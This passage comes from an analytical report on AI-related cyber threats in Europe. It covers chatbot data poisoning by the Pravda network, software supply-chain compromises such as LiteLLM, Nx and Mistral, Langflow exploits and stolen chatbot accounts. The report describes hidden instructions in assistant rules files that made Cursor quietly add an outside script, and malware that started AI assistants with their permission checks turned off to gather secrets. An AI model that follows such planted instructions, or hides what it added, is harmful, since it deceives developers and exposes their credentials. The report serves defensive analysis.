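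In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time. This figure includes cases where the chatbot gave no answer, so the comparable figure from the first test is about 52%, not 33%. If the two sets of questions were equally hard, the failure rate fell by more than half.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a much smaller effect. On 22 April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, from Manchester and from Bern. They asked each chatbot every question four times in each city, because chatbots can answer the same question differently, and read all 416 answers themselves. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited the network's sites. Most of the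 34 either warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third treated the network as one side in a set of "conflicting reports".

| Test | Chatbots | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | 450 | 34% repeated a false claim; another 18% gave no answer |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 4 | 416 | 5% supported a false claim; 8% cited the network |
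| NewsGuard, May 2025 | 10 | Not given | 24% repeated a false claim or gave no answer |

The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and for grouping claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. Their own study covered only one day, one language and four chatbots, and only five of its questions came from NewsGuard. The choice of questions and chatbots therefore explains part of the gap between 33% and 5%, but it is impossible to say how much.

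### Grooming or data voids

The researchers suggest that the false answers may instead come from data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. When someone asks about a rumour that only the Pravda network has written about, a search finds little besides the network's pages, so the chatbot bases its answer on them.

The pattern of citations fits this well. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard, and the answers to them cited the network 14 times. Another five closely matched obscure stories on the network's sites, for instance about biological laboratories in Armenia, and produced 20 citations. The remaining three concerned well-known falsehoods that major news media had already debunked, and produced none. The researchers argue that if flooding had changed chatbots' answers in general, the network should have been cited in those answers as well.

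This is good evidence against a broad effect, but weaker evidence about intent. A campaign could be deliberate even if it succeeds only on topics that few people ask about. A publisher that puts out nearly 10,000 articles a day can fill data voids on purpose, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* acknowledges that someone may create such voids artificially.

Citations also reveal little about training data. A link in an answer shows what the chatbot found in a search, whereas a model that had absorbed a falsehood in training would probably repeat it without a link. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, only four used the network's pages as support. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21, yet nearly all citations of the network came from Copilot. Either something other than the network's pages misled Gemini, or Gemini used those pages without citing them. Its false answers could have come from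 training data, other websites or invention, which the researchers say they cannot rule out.

Live search and training therefore deserve different ratings. The evidence for live search is at level two, because chatbots on the market cited the network's pages and sometimes repeated its claims, though only in answer to testers. Anyone who accepts that the operators were aiming at AI could reasonably rate it at level three. The evidence for training does not go beyond level one, because no audit has traced a false answer to Pravda articles in a model's training data. None of the tests identified a European who believed or acted on a false answer from either route.

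Search companies can drop the Pravda network's sites from the results they pass to chatbots, or attach a warning when a question falls into a data void, as the researchers suggest. Developers can exclude known sites from future training data, but the material is harder to keep out once other sites have copied it. DFRLab and its partner CheckFirst found links to the network in Wikipedia articles, which a filter on the Pravda sites would not block.

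## Attacks on AI coding tools and development pipelines

An attacker who gets into the tools that developers use to write and publish AI software can steal passwords within minutes, whereas poisoning a model's training data is slow and the result is uncertain. In March 2026 this kind of attack hit LiteLLM, a package that many AI applications use to reach language models. The same campaign led to the theft of data from the European Commission's cloud account.

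### How AI software is built and released

Most of the code in an AI application has nothing to do with AI. Developers write some of this code and take the rest from package indexes, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Packages usually depend on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, so one install command can fetch dozens of packages the developer has never heard of.

When a developer adds a change to the shared copy of the code, often on GitHub, a series of automated jobs tests the code, scans it for known flaws, builds the package and uploads it to the index. Programmers call this series a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline. The pipeline needs an access key, which works like a password, to upload the package, and it often holds keys to cloud accounts too. Developers also leave such keys in their code by mistake. Boutemeur and colleagues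 cite a 25% rise in the number of keys and other secrets detected in code repositories between 2023 and 2024.

AI coding assistants now suggest code and choose packages, and the newer ones also install the packages and run commands on the developer's computer.

An attacker who steals the upload key of a popular package can publish a new version under the project's name. Any developer or pipeline that installs the latest version then receives the attacker's code. If that code steals more upload keys, the attacker can do the same with other packages. CERT-EU describes a worm called Shai-Hulud that automated this in September 2025 and compromised more than 500 packages on npm. The usual defence is pinning, which means naming the exact version to install, so that a project stays on a version its developers have checked until they change it.

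### Hidden instructions in rules files

Coding assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot read a rules file, a text file with standing instructions about a project, such as the team's preferred code style. Teams share these files and copy them from public collections. In March 2025, Pillar Security showed that an attacker can use invisible characters to hide instructions in these files, a technique it called the "Rules File Backdoor". A person who opens the file sees only harmless text, but the assistant also reads the hidden instructions. When Pillar's researchers asked Cursor for a simple web page with such a file in place, it added a script from an outside site and did not mention this in its reply.

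An attack through a rules file is a form of indirect prompt injection, and it is harder to defend against than one through an email. A developer can tell a model to treat the text of an email as data, but a rules file exists to give the assistant instructions, so the assistant is working as designed when it follows malicious ones.

Cursor and GitHub said users are responsible for reviewing the code an assistant suggests. The added script was visible in the finished page, so a careful developer could have caught it. But people use these tools to produce code faster than they could write it themselves, and many will not read every line.

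ENISA's 2025 report lists the backdoor technique in a sentence that begins "Also observed was the targeting of the AI supply chain". The same sentence covers the malicious model files and the PyPI packages, which attackers did use. It qualifies those with "reportedly" but does not qualify the backdoor, so a reader would assume that attackers had used it too. ENISA's only source for the backdoor is Pillar's post. The case is at level two of the four levels of evidence because the technique worked on products people were using, although their makers did not accept that it was a flaw.

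### Invented package names

Slopsquatting depends on assistants inventing package names and repeating the same ones. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured both in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). They had 16 language models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples and checked whether the recommended packages existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for openly available models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

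An attacker can't register 200,000 packages without attracting attention, so it matters whether the invented names are predictable. The researchers took a sample of requests that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten reruns in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%. An attacker could therefore find names worth registering by asking a popular assistant common questions and noting which invented names recur.

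These figures describe models from 2023 and 2024, and current models probably invent fewer package names. Some assistants can also look up a package before recommending it. This prevents failed installations but not slopsquatting, because the lookup will find the package that the attacker registered under the invented name.

Security researcher Bar Lanyado tested the idea on the public in early 2024 by uploading an empty package called "huggingface-cli", a name that models often recommended although no such package existed. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and a project at Alibaba included it in its installation instructions. Automatic systems account for some of the downloads, but the Alibaba instructions show that people copied the invented name. The experiment puts slopsquatting at level two.

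The two agencies that mention slopsquatting differ in how firmly they present it as a real practice. Boutemeur and colleagues write only that the term "was introduced". ANSSI writes that the practice "est également utilisée" ("is also used") and says, in the present tense, that attackers exploit AI's hallucinations to get malicious packages into the software supply chain. ANSSI's preceding sentences, on malicious models and MCP, describe what *can* happen, so the change of verb looks like a claim that slopsquatting is already happening.

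Both agencies cite the same source, an April 2025 post by the security company Socket, and neither names a malicious package or a victim. ENISA's wording is safer, but it doesn't indicate how serious the threat is. ANSSI may know of cases it cannot publish, and the attack would be easy to carry out. But a claim that attackers use a technique needs at least one documented case, so slopsquatting stays at level two on the public evidence.

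A real case could also be hard to recognise. Criminals have long used typosquatting, which means registering names that resemble those of popular packages and waiting for someone to mistype one. Investigators who find a malicious package with a plausible name can see what its code does, but usually not whether the victim got the name from a chatbot, found it on a forum or mistyped another name.

### Insecure and malicious MCP servers

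An MCP server is a small program that gives a language model access to a tool, such as a mailbox or a database. Developers install these servers from the same indexes as other packages. The server runs with whatever access its user grants, and the model's user rarely sees what the server does.

ANSSI writes that attackers can exploit flaws in MCP components, and that MCP servers enlarge the attack surface if their operators do not secure them well enough. It notes that a server may run on the user's own machine or on someone else's. As with slopsquatting, ANSSI gives no example. Its source is a December 2025 article by Elastic Security Labs on possible attacks and defences.

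A flaw of this kind turned up in widely used code four months later. Anthropic, which created MCP, publishes a toolkit for building MCP software. One of its functions starts a server on the local machine by running whatever command it receives. The security company OX Security published an advisory about this in April 2026. LiteLLM (2026) had built the function into its product, so an attacker who had a valid key and could register a new MCP server could make the machine running LiteLLM run any command. LiteLLM fixed the problem in version 1.83.7. This case is at level two.

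An attacker who publishes a malicious server does not need to exploit a flaw. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an npm package that let an AI assistant send email through the Postmark service. The first fifteen versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address belonging to the package's author. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package.

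This attack is level three and much simpler than EchoLeak. The attacker did not need to trick a model, because users had handed over their email. It happened almost five months before ANSSI's synthesis appeared, so ANSSI could have reported that somebody had used a malicious MCP server to steal email, but it wrote only that attackers could exploit flaws.

### Ultralytics and Nx

Ultralytics makes a popular Python package for recognising objects in images. On 4 and 5 December 2024, its own pipeline published two versions, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, that contained a cryptocurrency miner, which uses the victim's computer to earn money for the attacker. The attacker had proposed a change to the project on GitHub and hidden a command in the name of the branch, the label for that set of changes. An automated job read the name and executed the command. Two days after Ultralytics removed those versions,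 the attacker published 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 with an upload key that the project had not revoked.

Running a miner is a poor use of such access, because an attacker who controls a package on thousands of developers' machines could have stolen their passwords or changed the models they were training. The choice suggests someone who wanted quick money and had no particular interest in AI, beyond the powerful computers that people who train image models tend to own.

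The August 2025 attack on Nx, a non-AI tool for building JavaScript projects, involved AI in the opposite way. According to Nx's maintainers, an attacker again got a command into an automated job, this time through the title of a proposed change, and stole the key for publishing to npm. On 26 August the attacker published eight malicious versions (20.9.0 to 20.12.0 and 21.5.0 to 21.8.0), which stayed online for several hours.

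When a developer installed one of them, a script searched the computer for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also checked whether the developer had Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q installed as a command-line assistant. If so, it started the assistant with its permission checks turned off and asked it to list files that might contain secrets. The script then uploaded what it found to a public page in the victim's GitHub account. Security companies counted more than a thousand stolen GitHub keys that still worked.

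The Nx script used the assistants as tools, so it was an attack with AI by this reference's definition. But it also depended on the assistants being badly protected, since a program without permission to read the developer's files directly could have used the assistant's permission, which is the confused deputy problem again. In practice, the malware already had the developer's own access and gained little except a search tool that antivirus programs trust.

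Both attacks are at level three. Neither project named any organisation that lost data.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM lets a program call models from many companies through a single interface. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 soon after. PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the two versions contained a program that collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys people use to log in to servers. The program encrypted this data and sent it to an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. The malicious code in version 1.82.7 was in LiteLLM's gateway, which passes requests to the models. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the code could run even when nobody was using LiteLLM.

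*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, traces the theft to the pipeline's security scan. The scan used Trivy, a free tool that looks for known flaws in software, and always fetched the newest version. Attackers had compromised Trivy a few days earlier. All pipeline steps shared one environment, which stored the long-lasting keys for publishing LiteLLM as ordinary settings, so the compromised scanner could read them. Dholakia and Jaff present this as their understanding a few days after the attack.

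With the keys, the attacker could upload packages directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code on GitHub. A user who read the source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong, because it no longer matched the package on PyPI.

Many of the people at risk had never chosen to install LiteLLM themselves. LiteLLM warned in its notice that agent frameworks, MCP servers and other AI tools may install the package as a dependency. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run bundle, were safe because its makers had pinned the versions of everything inside. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check for the malicious versions and to replace all their keys if they found one.

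LiteLLM named no victims in its notices, so the case stays at level three. Some victims of the wider campaign have been named. Hartman (2026), who tracked the campaign for the SANS Internet Storm Center, lists Mercor AI, an American company that recruits specialists to help train models, as the first to come forward.

### LiteLLM's second compromise, and Mistral

LiteLLM paused its releases for a week while outside investigators examined the code. According to the notes for *v1.83.0*, the first release after the pause, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline with separate environments and keys that expire quickly. It also began signing its Docker images so that users could check where a copy came from.

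On 21 October 2026 the new pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. It contained malware that stole credentials and loaded tools for running further code on the victim's machine. The attack also reached the public Docker images, which had been safe in March. Customers with the private enterprise edition were not affected.

A signature proves that a release came from a project's pipeline. Checking signatures would have exposed the false packages in March, because the attacker had uploaded them from outside it. In October the attacker used the pipeline itself, so the signature made the malicious version look more trustworthy.

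Between the two attacks, a similar one affected Mistral, the French developer of language models. Mistral (2026) reported that on 11 and 12 May a worm had led to malicious versions of its npm and PyPI packages, which programmers use to call its models. The worm had spread through TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, and Mistral found that one of its developers' devices was affected. The malicious versions were online for roughly three hours. Mistral found no effect on its infrastructure.

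The npm packages in the attack did not work because they referred to a missing file, but the PyPI package did. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) states that the package ran malicious code on Linux computers as soon as a program loaded it. As with LiteLLM in March, someone had uploaded the package without going through the project's normal release process.

This is the best candidate for level four among the attacks on AI supply chains described here. Real attackers carried it out, the package belongs to the supply chain of any application built on Mistral's models, and Mistral is an identified European victim. However, the attack's significance is limited because the known damage was small and there is no sign that Mistral was specifically targeted. The worm hit more than 170 npm packages, most of which have no connection with the company.

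### The European Commission's cloud account

The compromised Trivy scanner also gave attackers access to europa.eu, the platform that hosts the public websites of the Commission and other EU bodies. CERT-EU (2026) published a detailed account of the breach in agreement with the Commission.

On 19 March the attackers obtained a key to the Commission's cloud account at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The same day they used a scanning tool to look for more keys. They also created a new key for an existing user, which would be less noticeable than a new user. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts on 24 March and shut off the attackers' access the next day.

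By then the attackers had copied 340 gigabytes of data, or 91.7 when compressed. It came from the websites of up to 71 clients of the hosting service, including 42 parts of the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. The data included names, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files from outgoing email. Most of the files were automatic notifications, but some quoted messages from members of the public. ShinyHunters, a group that extorts money by threatening to publish stolen data, put all the data online on 28 March. No websites went down, and CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved on to the Commission's other AWS accounts, though the key would have allowed it.

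CERT-EU has high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy. The dates match, the Trivy malware searched for this kind of key, and the Commission had been running a compromised version that it received as a normal update. The last point is the strongest, because it means the attackers' code was inside the Commission's systems at the right time.

The breach belongs to the same campaign as the March attack on LiteLLM. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, attributes the Trivy compromise to a group called TeamPCP. Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) also links the group to attacks on LiteLLM, KICS and Telnyx. LiteLLM independently traced its own compromise to Trivy. OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws and malicious packages, also attributes the worm that hit Mistral to TeamPCP. It is unclear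 whether TeamPCP passed the Commission's data to ShinyHunters or ShinyHunters had a larger part in the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Attackers obtain the Commission's AWS key through Trivy |
| 24 March | Malicious LiteLLM versions appear on PyPI; the Commission receives its first alerts |
| 25 March | The Commission shuts off the attackers' access |
| 28 March | ShinyHunters publishes the Commission's data |
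| 11–12 May | Malicious versions of Mistral's packages appear on npm and PyPI |

However, the attackers had the Commission's key five days before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed, so the Commission did not lose its data through LiteLLM. CERT-EU's account does not mention LiteLLM, and nothing in it involves an AI system. The breach is level-four evidence for attacks on the software supply chain, not evidence that attackers used AI software to get into an EU institution. It also shows that attackers can get into European public bodies by one of the same routes they use to get into AI software.

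### What the threat reports mention

The threat reports name the techniques from the weaker end of this range and mostly leave out the real compromises. This is partly because the LiteLLM and Mistral compromises and the Commission breach all happened in 2026, whereas ANSSI's synthesis, CERT-EU's annual report and ENISA's latest *Threat Landscape* cover 2025. CERT-EU released its annual report on 8 April 2026, only days after its account of the Commission breach.

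The Ultralytics attack fell within the period covered by ENISA's 2025 edition, but the report does not mention it in its passage on AI or in the one on software dependencies, which describes malicious npm packages from the North Korean group Lazarus. The Nx attack happened in 2025, but ANSSI's synthesis and CERT-EU's annual report for that year do not name it.

| Case | Date | Level of evidence | Treatment in European threat reports |
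|---|---|---|---|
| Rules File Backdoor | March 2025 | Two | ENISA lists it among things "observed" |
| Slopsquatting | Named in 2025 | Two | ENISA: the term "was introduced"; ANSSI: the practice "is also used" |
| MCP flaws | 2025–2026 | Two | ANSSI: attackers "can" exploit them |
| Malicious MCP server (postmark-mcp) | September 2025 | Three | Not named by ANSSI or CERT-EU |
| Ultralytics | December 2024 | Three | Not in ENISA's 2025 passages on AI and dependencies |
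| Nx | August 2025 | Three | Not named by ANSSI or CERT-EU |
| LiteLLM | March and October 2026 | Three | Too late for the reports on 2025 |
| Mistral's packages | May 2026 | Four, with little known damage | Too late for the reports on 2025 |
| The Commission's cloud account | March 2026 | Four, but not an attack on AI | CERT-EU's own incident account |

CERT-EU recorded 73 incidents in 2025 involving 25 development tools, including GitHub, PyPI and the code editor VS Code, and calls this a sharp increase. Most involved malicious packages, compromised dependencies or malicious extensions for code editors. The npm index alone accounted for 26 incidents. Part of the rise is due to CERT-EU expanding its automated monitoring that year. Elsewhere in the same report, it says that the supply-chain compromises it observed directly had fallen slightly.

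At least one of the incidents CERT-EU counted involved AI software. Its breakdown by vendor lists 36 incidents across five Meta products, including PyTorch, but CERT-EU does not describe what happened to PyTorch.

### Attacks on AI, or ordinary attacks that hit AI software

LiteLLM is part of the AI supply chain because applications depend on it to reach their models, but it is less clear that the attack on it was about AI. TeamPCP also compromised two security scanners and the software of Telnyx, a telecommunications company. Its malware looked for cloud keys and passwords, which are worth the same to a thief whatever the victim's business. The attack on Trivy had the same method and purpose at LiteLLM, where it hit a build tool in an AI supply chain, and at the Commission, where it hit a web host.

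The remedies are also the same. CERT-EU advises organisations to pin the tools in their pipelines, give each job only the credentials it needs, and verify updates before use. Dholakia and Jaff list almost the same measures for LiteLLM. None of these measures involves models, training data or prompts, and a security team that applied them to all its software would not need a separate programme for AI.

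There are still reasons to track these cases as attacks on AI. A gateway such as LiteLLM handles a company's requests to several model providers, so an intruder there may be able to read confidential prompts or run up large bills. AI packages also change quickly. LiteLLM went from version 1.83 to 1.107 in less than seven months, and users who always install the newest version take a risk each time. Dholakia and Jaff plan to wait before adopting new versions of their dependencies. Waiting one day would have protected users from both of LiteLLM's malicious releases and from Mistral's, which were all withdrawn within a day. Organisations have to weigh this delay against CERT-EU's advice to patch internet-facing systems promptly. They could reasonably patch their firewalls at once but wait until the next day to install a new build tool.

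The statistics depend heavily on how an attack on AI is defined. If the definition includes every attack on a tool that AI developers use, most of CERT-EU's 73 incidents qualify, because AI developers use GitHub and PyPI like everyone else. Readers would learn very little about AI from that count. If the definition includes only attacks that exploit a model's own behaviour, slopsquatting and the Rules File Backdoor qualify but LiteLLM does not, so the count omits the attacks with real victims.

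A middle option is to count an attack when the compromised product exists mainly to build or run AI systems. This would include Ultralytics, LiteLLM, Mistral's packages and postmark-mcp, and exclude Nx, Trivy and the Commission breach. Agencies could apply this test without guessing the attackers' motives, and CERT-EU already records the affected product for each incident.

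## Software flaws, exposed AI servers and stolen accounts

Attackers also get into AI systems the way they get into any other system, by exploiting a software flaw, finding a server that its owner left open, or logging in with a stolen password. ANSSI judged in 2025 that these classic scenarios were the most credible attacks on AI systems. Since then, attackers have used a growing number of flaws to break into servers running Langflow, a popular tool for building AI applications.

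### The Langflow flaw of 2025

Langflow users build an application on screen by connecting boxes. One box might read a document, the next send it to a language model, and a third display the answer. Users can also write Python code for these boxes, so Langflow has a function that checks code for mistakes.

In versions before 1.3.0, anyone who could reach a Langflow server could send code to this function without logging in, and Langflow executed the code as part of the check. A Python function normally does nothing until a program calls it, but Python evaluates some parts of the definition immediately, such as the default values of its inputs. An attacker could put a command there and the server would run it. Version 1.3.0 fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-3248, by requiring a login. The flaw is rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity and, unlike EchoLeak, actually allowed remote code execution.

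The US agency CISA added this flaw to its list of flaws known to have been exploited by attackers on 5 May 2025. The entry, which GCVE reproduces, set a deadline of 26 May to fix the software or stop using it. It lists the flaw's use in ransomware campaigns as unknown.

Trend Micro's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet* describes a campaign in which attackers first compiled a list of Langflow servers on the public internet, possibly with a search engine for connected devices. They broke in with attack code published on GitHub, then ran commands to learn about the servers. One command printed the server's environment variables, where developers often store the keys to AI services and databases. Finally, the attackers downloaded Flodrix, malware that adds a computer to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that can flood websites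 with traffic.

In the case Trend Micro investigated, the attackers started the malware with an invalid parameter, so it contacted their server and then deleted itself. Trend Micro thinks they were surveying vulnerable servers to pick valuable targets for later. Trend Micro names no victims, so the flaw is at level three of the four levels of evidence. If a hijacked Langflow server joined a DDoS attack, ENISA's statistics would probably include only the website it flooded.

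The Langflow flaw that Boutemeur and colleagues mention is almost certainly this one. It had been on CISA's list for eight weeks by the end of their reporting period, so they could have said that attackers were using it.

### Eleven more exploited flaws

In August 2026, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, counted twelve Langflow flaws that attackers had exploited. Only one of them was known to be exploited before 2026. The three work for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws and keeps its own list. Six of the twelve are also on CISA's list:

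| Flaw | Type | On VulnCheck's list | On CISA's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Code check open to anyone | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Account takeover, then code execution | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Use of code from an untrusted source | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection through public applications | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
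| CVE-2026-55255 | Access to other users' data | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Code injection | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 |

CISA listed one of these flaws more than five months after VulnCheck did, and another almost four months after. A company that waits for CISA's list before patching can therefore be months late.

Neither list shows how many attacks there were or whom they hit. When CISA warned of attacks using CVE-2025-34291, it gave no details of their nature or scope, according to heise online's *Vulnerabilities in Trend Micro Apex One and Langflow under attack*. The lists also don't distinguish heavy use of a flaw from a brief attempt. Both lists include CVE-2026-33017 and CVE-2026-55255, which the security company Sysdig saw one attacker use against the same Langflow server in the same week. The attacker worked persistently on CVE-2026-33017, which gives control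 of the server without a login, but sent only two requests for CVE-2026-55255, although Sysdig gives CVE-2026-55255 the higher severity score.

### Warnings from Belgium and Germany

CVE-2026-33017 is a flaw in how Langflow runs public applications. Langflow users can publish an application, such as a chatbot for a company's website, that visitors can use without an account. The server should have run only the version the owner published, but it also accepted versions supplied by visitors and ran any code in them. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that attackers began exploiting the flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure.

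The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national agency, told organisations to install the update with the highest priority after testing it. It cited researchers' reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw and scanning the internet for it. In the same month, BSI's *WID-SEC-W-2026-0823* (2026) warned that attackers could use several Langflow flaws to run their own code, obtain information and possibly alter data. BSI rated the severity as high. In June, BSI's *WID-SEC-W-2026-1970* (2026) gave the same rating to a flaw that lets an anonymous attacker disrupt Langflow and obtain information.

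Alerts like these reach administrators much faster than threat reports. Attacks from March 2026 will probably not appear in ENISA's yearly report until 2027. But the Belgian agency needed only a credible report of attacks somewhere in the world to justify urgent patching, so its alert is not evidence that anyone had attacked a Belgian organisation.

The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium also warned of CVE-2026-33475, a flaw in the automated jobs that process changes to Langflow's code on GitHub. The flaw allows the same method attackers used against Ultralytics and Nx. For Langflow, the agency cited a public proof of concept, which is level-two evidence.

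### What intruders did on decoy servers

Reiter and colleagues put real, vulnerable copies of Langflow on the internet to see what attackers wanted. They recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks using three of the flaws. This count is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because one automated tool can attack the same server thousands of times.

They describe two intruders in detail. One reached a decoy on 20 May 2026, eight days after it went online. Over the next two weeks, this intruder installed a remote-control program and a tool that searched for passwords and keys. The tool collected what it found and sent it out in about 20 seconds.

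The other intruder got in on 22 April through the 2025 flaw, which Langflow had fixed a year earlier. This intruder started mining cryptocurrency in late May and switched off the server's activity logging in June. The intruder then used the decoy to look for further targets and moved on to another machine.

These records come from decoys, so they do not identify a victim. They are still good evidence that attackers broke into real servers, because the decoys ran the genuine software and an intruder had no obvious reason to treat them differently from any other Langflow server. Trend Micro's *Cryptomining mit neuem Verbreitungsweg* describes a similar campaign that exploited CVE-2026-33017. The campaign used old mining tools, and only the route through exposed AI applications was new.

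### Servers left open

Reiter and colleagues found hundreds of still-vulnerable Langflow servers on the internet, with the highest concentration in the United States, but they give no figure for Europe. Hundreds is a small number for such a popular tool, though each server may hold the keys to several other systems.

Brief IA's *Resilience & Cyber-Security* (2026), a French-language digest, reports that anyone could access 175,000 Ollama servers without a password. Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own hardware. The digest cites June 2026 research by Sysdig and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. One attacker reportedly used such servers to run a program that finds weaknesses in other systems, writes attack code and tries to gain wider access, all without human help.

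If the digest is right, the attacker needed no software flaw, because an open server accepts requests from anyone. The owner pays for the electricity and hardware and may notice only that the model has become slow. The case is an attack both on AI and with AI, since the attacker hijacked somebody's model and then used it as a tool. But the digest is a secondhand source, and the 175,000 servers were open, not necessarily hijacked. One attacker using a few open servers would be enough for level three.

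### A flaw in a different "ChatGPT"

ENISA's 2025 report gives another example of vulnerable AI infrastructure, CVE-2024-27564. Boutemeur and colleagues place this flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT system, but the official record names a different product. MITRE's *CVE-2024-27564* (2024), the entry in the public catalogue of flaws, lists the vendor as "dirk1983" and the product as "mm1.ltd source code". INCIBE's *CVE-2024-27564* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the product as dirk1983's "chatgpt" and rates the flaw as medium, at 5.8 out of 10. ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025) explains that this software is separate from OpenAI's ChatGPT.

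The mistake probably comes from the project's name. James Brine's *CVE-2024-27564 Information* (2024) contains an early copy of the record, which places the flaw in "ChatGPT commit f9f4bbc" (a commit is a saved state of a project's code). ENISA's report uses the same commit number. The MITRE record, last updated on 20 March 2025, now describes the project's name as misleading. ENISA published its report more than six months after that update.

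The vulnerable script fetches pictures from a web address that the user supplies. An attacker can therefore make the server request any address, including one inside the owner's network that outsiders cannot normally reach. This attack is called server-side request forgery.

The security company Veriti, ENISA's source, counted 10,479 attempts to exploit the flaw in one week, all from a single internet address, according to ThaiCERT. An attempt is any request that matches the attack. Scanning tools send such requests to long lists of addresses without checking whether they run the vulnerable program, so a bank that has never used dirk1983's software could log an attempt. Veriti also found that 35% of affected organisations lacked adequate protection, but this figure is about the settings of firewalls and similar products and does not show that these organisations ran the program.

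There is some evidence of attacks on European organisations. Positive Technologies' *Unknown · Pictureproxy.Php · CVE-2024-27564* lists Germany and the UK among the targeted countries, though it also attributes the flaw to ChatGPT. The attempts may not all have been random scanning, since CrowdSec's *dirk1983/chatgpt* describes a fairly even mix of opportunistic and targeted attackers.

Little activity remained by September 2026. Decoys run by the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors the internet for attacks, recorded a single connection on 5 September, according to the GCVE entry. One source in the entry classes the flaw as exploited, but CISA has not added it to its list of exploited flaws. The number of attempts cannot settle this disagreement because it does not show whether any succeeded. The case is therefore level two with many attempts, and it provides no evidence of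 an attack on OpenAI.

### Stolen ChatGPT accounts

In its 2026 synthesis, ANSSI writes that criminals compromised more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts between 2022 and 2023 and sold them on forums. They used infostealers such as Rhadamanthys, which copy the passwords and session cookies stored in a victim's browser. A session cookie keeps a user logged in to a website, so a thief who has one may not need the password.

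ANSSI's source is a 22 June 2023 article in the French newspaper Les Echos. The malware was on the users' own computers and would normally have taken their email and banking passwords as well. The article's headline, which calls ChatGPT the victim of massive hacking, wrongly suggests a break-in at OpenAI. ANSSI states the figure in the past tense, without the conditional it uses for many other secondhand claims.

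The figure was more than two and a half years old when ANSSI published it in a report on the 2025 threat. The article appeared less than seven months after ChatGPT became available. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many chatbot accounts criminals hold today, and the total is probably higher now because far more people have such accounts. ANSSI does not break the figure down by country.

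A stolen account can expose everything its owner has typed into the chatbot, which is why ANSSI is concerned about employees who use chatbots for work. Current accounts can be worth even more to a thief because they can be connected to other services. The ChatGPT account used in the ShadowLeak research, for example, was connected to a Gmail inbox. The sale of an account does not show that the buyer read any confidential chats, but the theft alone is enough for level three. Alongside these thefts, ANSSI lists accidental leaks by employees, which involve no attacker.

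### Hijacked browser extensions

An attacker who steals a software publisher's account can reach far more people than one who steals a user's. Browsers normally install extension updates automatically, so anyone who can publish an update can send malicious code to every user without tricking any of them.

The Chrome campaign of late 2024 that Boutemeur and colleagues describe exploited this kind of trust. The case is well documented because at least one affected company, the American data-security firm Cyberhaven, has described the incident involving its own extension. Boutemeur and colleagues cite its account.

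The attackers probably favoured AI and virtual private network (VPN) extensions because many people install them and give them broad access to their browsing, not because of any interest in AI itself. The two kinds of extension have little else in common. An extension that summarises web pages has to read those pages, so a hijacked version can read them too. Counting only products that exist mainly to build or run AI systems would capture only part of this campaign, because some of the AI extensions would qualify but none of the VPN extensions would.

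### Are classic attacks the most credible?

ANSSI's press release *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) gives two examples of classic scenarios. Attackers can hijack the accounts of users or administrators, or exploit flaws in an AI system's software components. The theft of ChatGPT accounts fits the first scenario, and the exploitation of Langflow fits the second. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used both methods.

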